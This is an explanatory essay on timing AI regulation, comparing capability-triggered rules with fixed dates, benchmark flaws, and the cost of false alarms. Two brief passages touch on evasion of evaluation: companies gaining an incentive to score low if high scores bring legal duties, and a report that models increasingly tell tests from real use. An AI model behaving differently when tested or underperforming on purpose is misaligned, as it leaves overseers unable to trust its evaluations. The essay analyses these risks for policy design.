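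Laws change more slowly than AI capabilities. An amending law postponed the European Union's duties for high-risk AI, including systems for screening job applicants, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Illinois is due to require AI audits from 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will be three to eight times today's length when the first EU duties start, and seven to 32 times when the second group starts.

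This is less serious for the EU than it sounds, because the EU's high-risk duties depend on what people use AI for, and AI use has stayed much closer to forecasts than test scores have. A delay of a year or two matters less for software that screens job applicants than for a model that could help with a cyberattack, because such a model can do harm as soon as one person has access to it.

### Measured triggers and fixed dates

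An alternative is a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a measured level of ability. Several AI companies' safety policies already work this way. Such a rule doesn't require anyone to predict a year, which is an advantage when forecasts have missed by four or five years. Sarma and colleagues favour this approach for security, arguing that a model able to help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even before it goes on sale.

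But such triggers depend on reliable tests. A law set to take effect when a model scores 75% on the original FrontierMath problems might never do so, because so many of those problems had errors. A law tied to a score of 33% on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro could take effect because of a lucky score, since that part has so few problems. Independent testing can also take weeks or months after a model's release.

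Policy triggers based on test scores also change how companies behave. Companies usually want high scores, and Meta once entered a specially tuned version of a model in a public ranking. If a high score brought new legal duties, companies would have a reason to want low scores. Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which may make the scores less reliable.

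Fixed dates avoid these problems because a company knows when it must comply, a court can enforce the deadline, and nobody can escape it by scoring badly on a test. But the date may have little to do with the danger, and legislators can move it, as the EU has done.

The right choice depends partly on the cost of a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a warning is real, L the loss from ignoring a real danger, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting is better when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when

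p > C / (C + L).

If ignoring a real danger does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, it makes sense to act on any warning with more than a 5% chance of being right. This is the usual argument for preparing early. Sarma and colleagues point out that it can justify almost anything if the harm from ignoring the danger is large enough, and that the harm from a false alarm is easy to underestimate. Rules can favour big companies that can afford lawyers, hold back open models and defensive tools, and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

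False alarms also make people less willing to believe the next warning, and officials can treat a warning as a false alarm before its date arrives. *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian version of an MIT Technology Review article by Lovely, describes what happened after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. David Sacks, President Trump's chief AI adviser, said the pessimists' predictions had been wrong, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and effectively disproved. Yet even the year in the title of *AI 2027* had not arrived. A single disappointing product is as weak a basis for long forecasts as a single impressive score.

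This is a reason to match the response to the evidence. When AI matched virologists on a written test, nobody had shown that it could help a beginner in a laboratory, so it made sense to add extra filters to a model's answers but not to impose a permanent ban. Filters are inexpensive, and a company can remove them if the concern proves unfounded.

Some preparations need a start date even if the policies they support wait for a trigger. Training government testers takes years, and so does passing laws for better unemployment insurance or retraining. Sarma and colleagues suggest that support for workers can begin when job losses appear in the statistics, but only if governments have built the system beforehand. If AI advances more slowly than expected, the trained testers will still be useful.

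Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy much. They prefer triggers that make officials reconsider their assumptions. One example is AI showing it can complete software projects lasting several weeks without help. The web browser and the C compiler arguably meet that trigger if one success is enough, but reliable success is far off, because agents still often fail at much shorter tasks in OpenAI's own research. Whoever writes such a trigger has to choose between these standards, and that choice could move the date by years.
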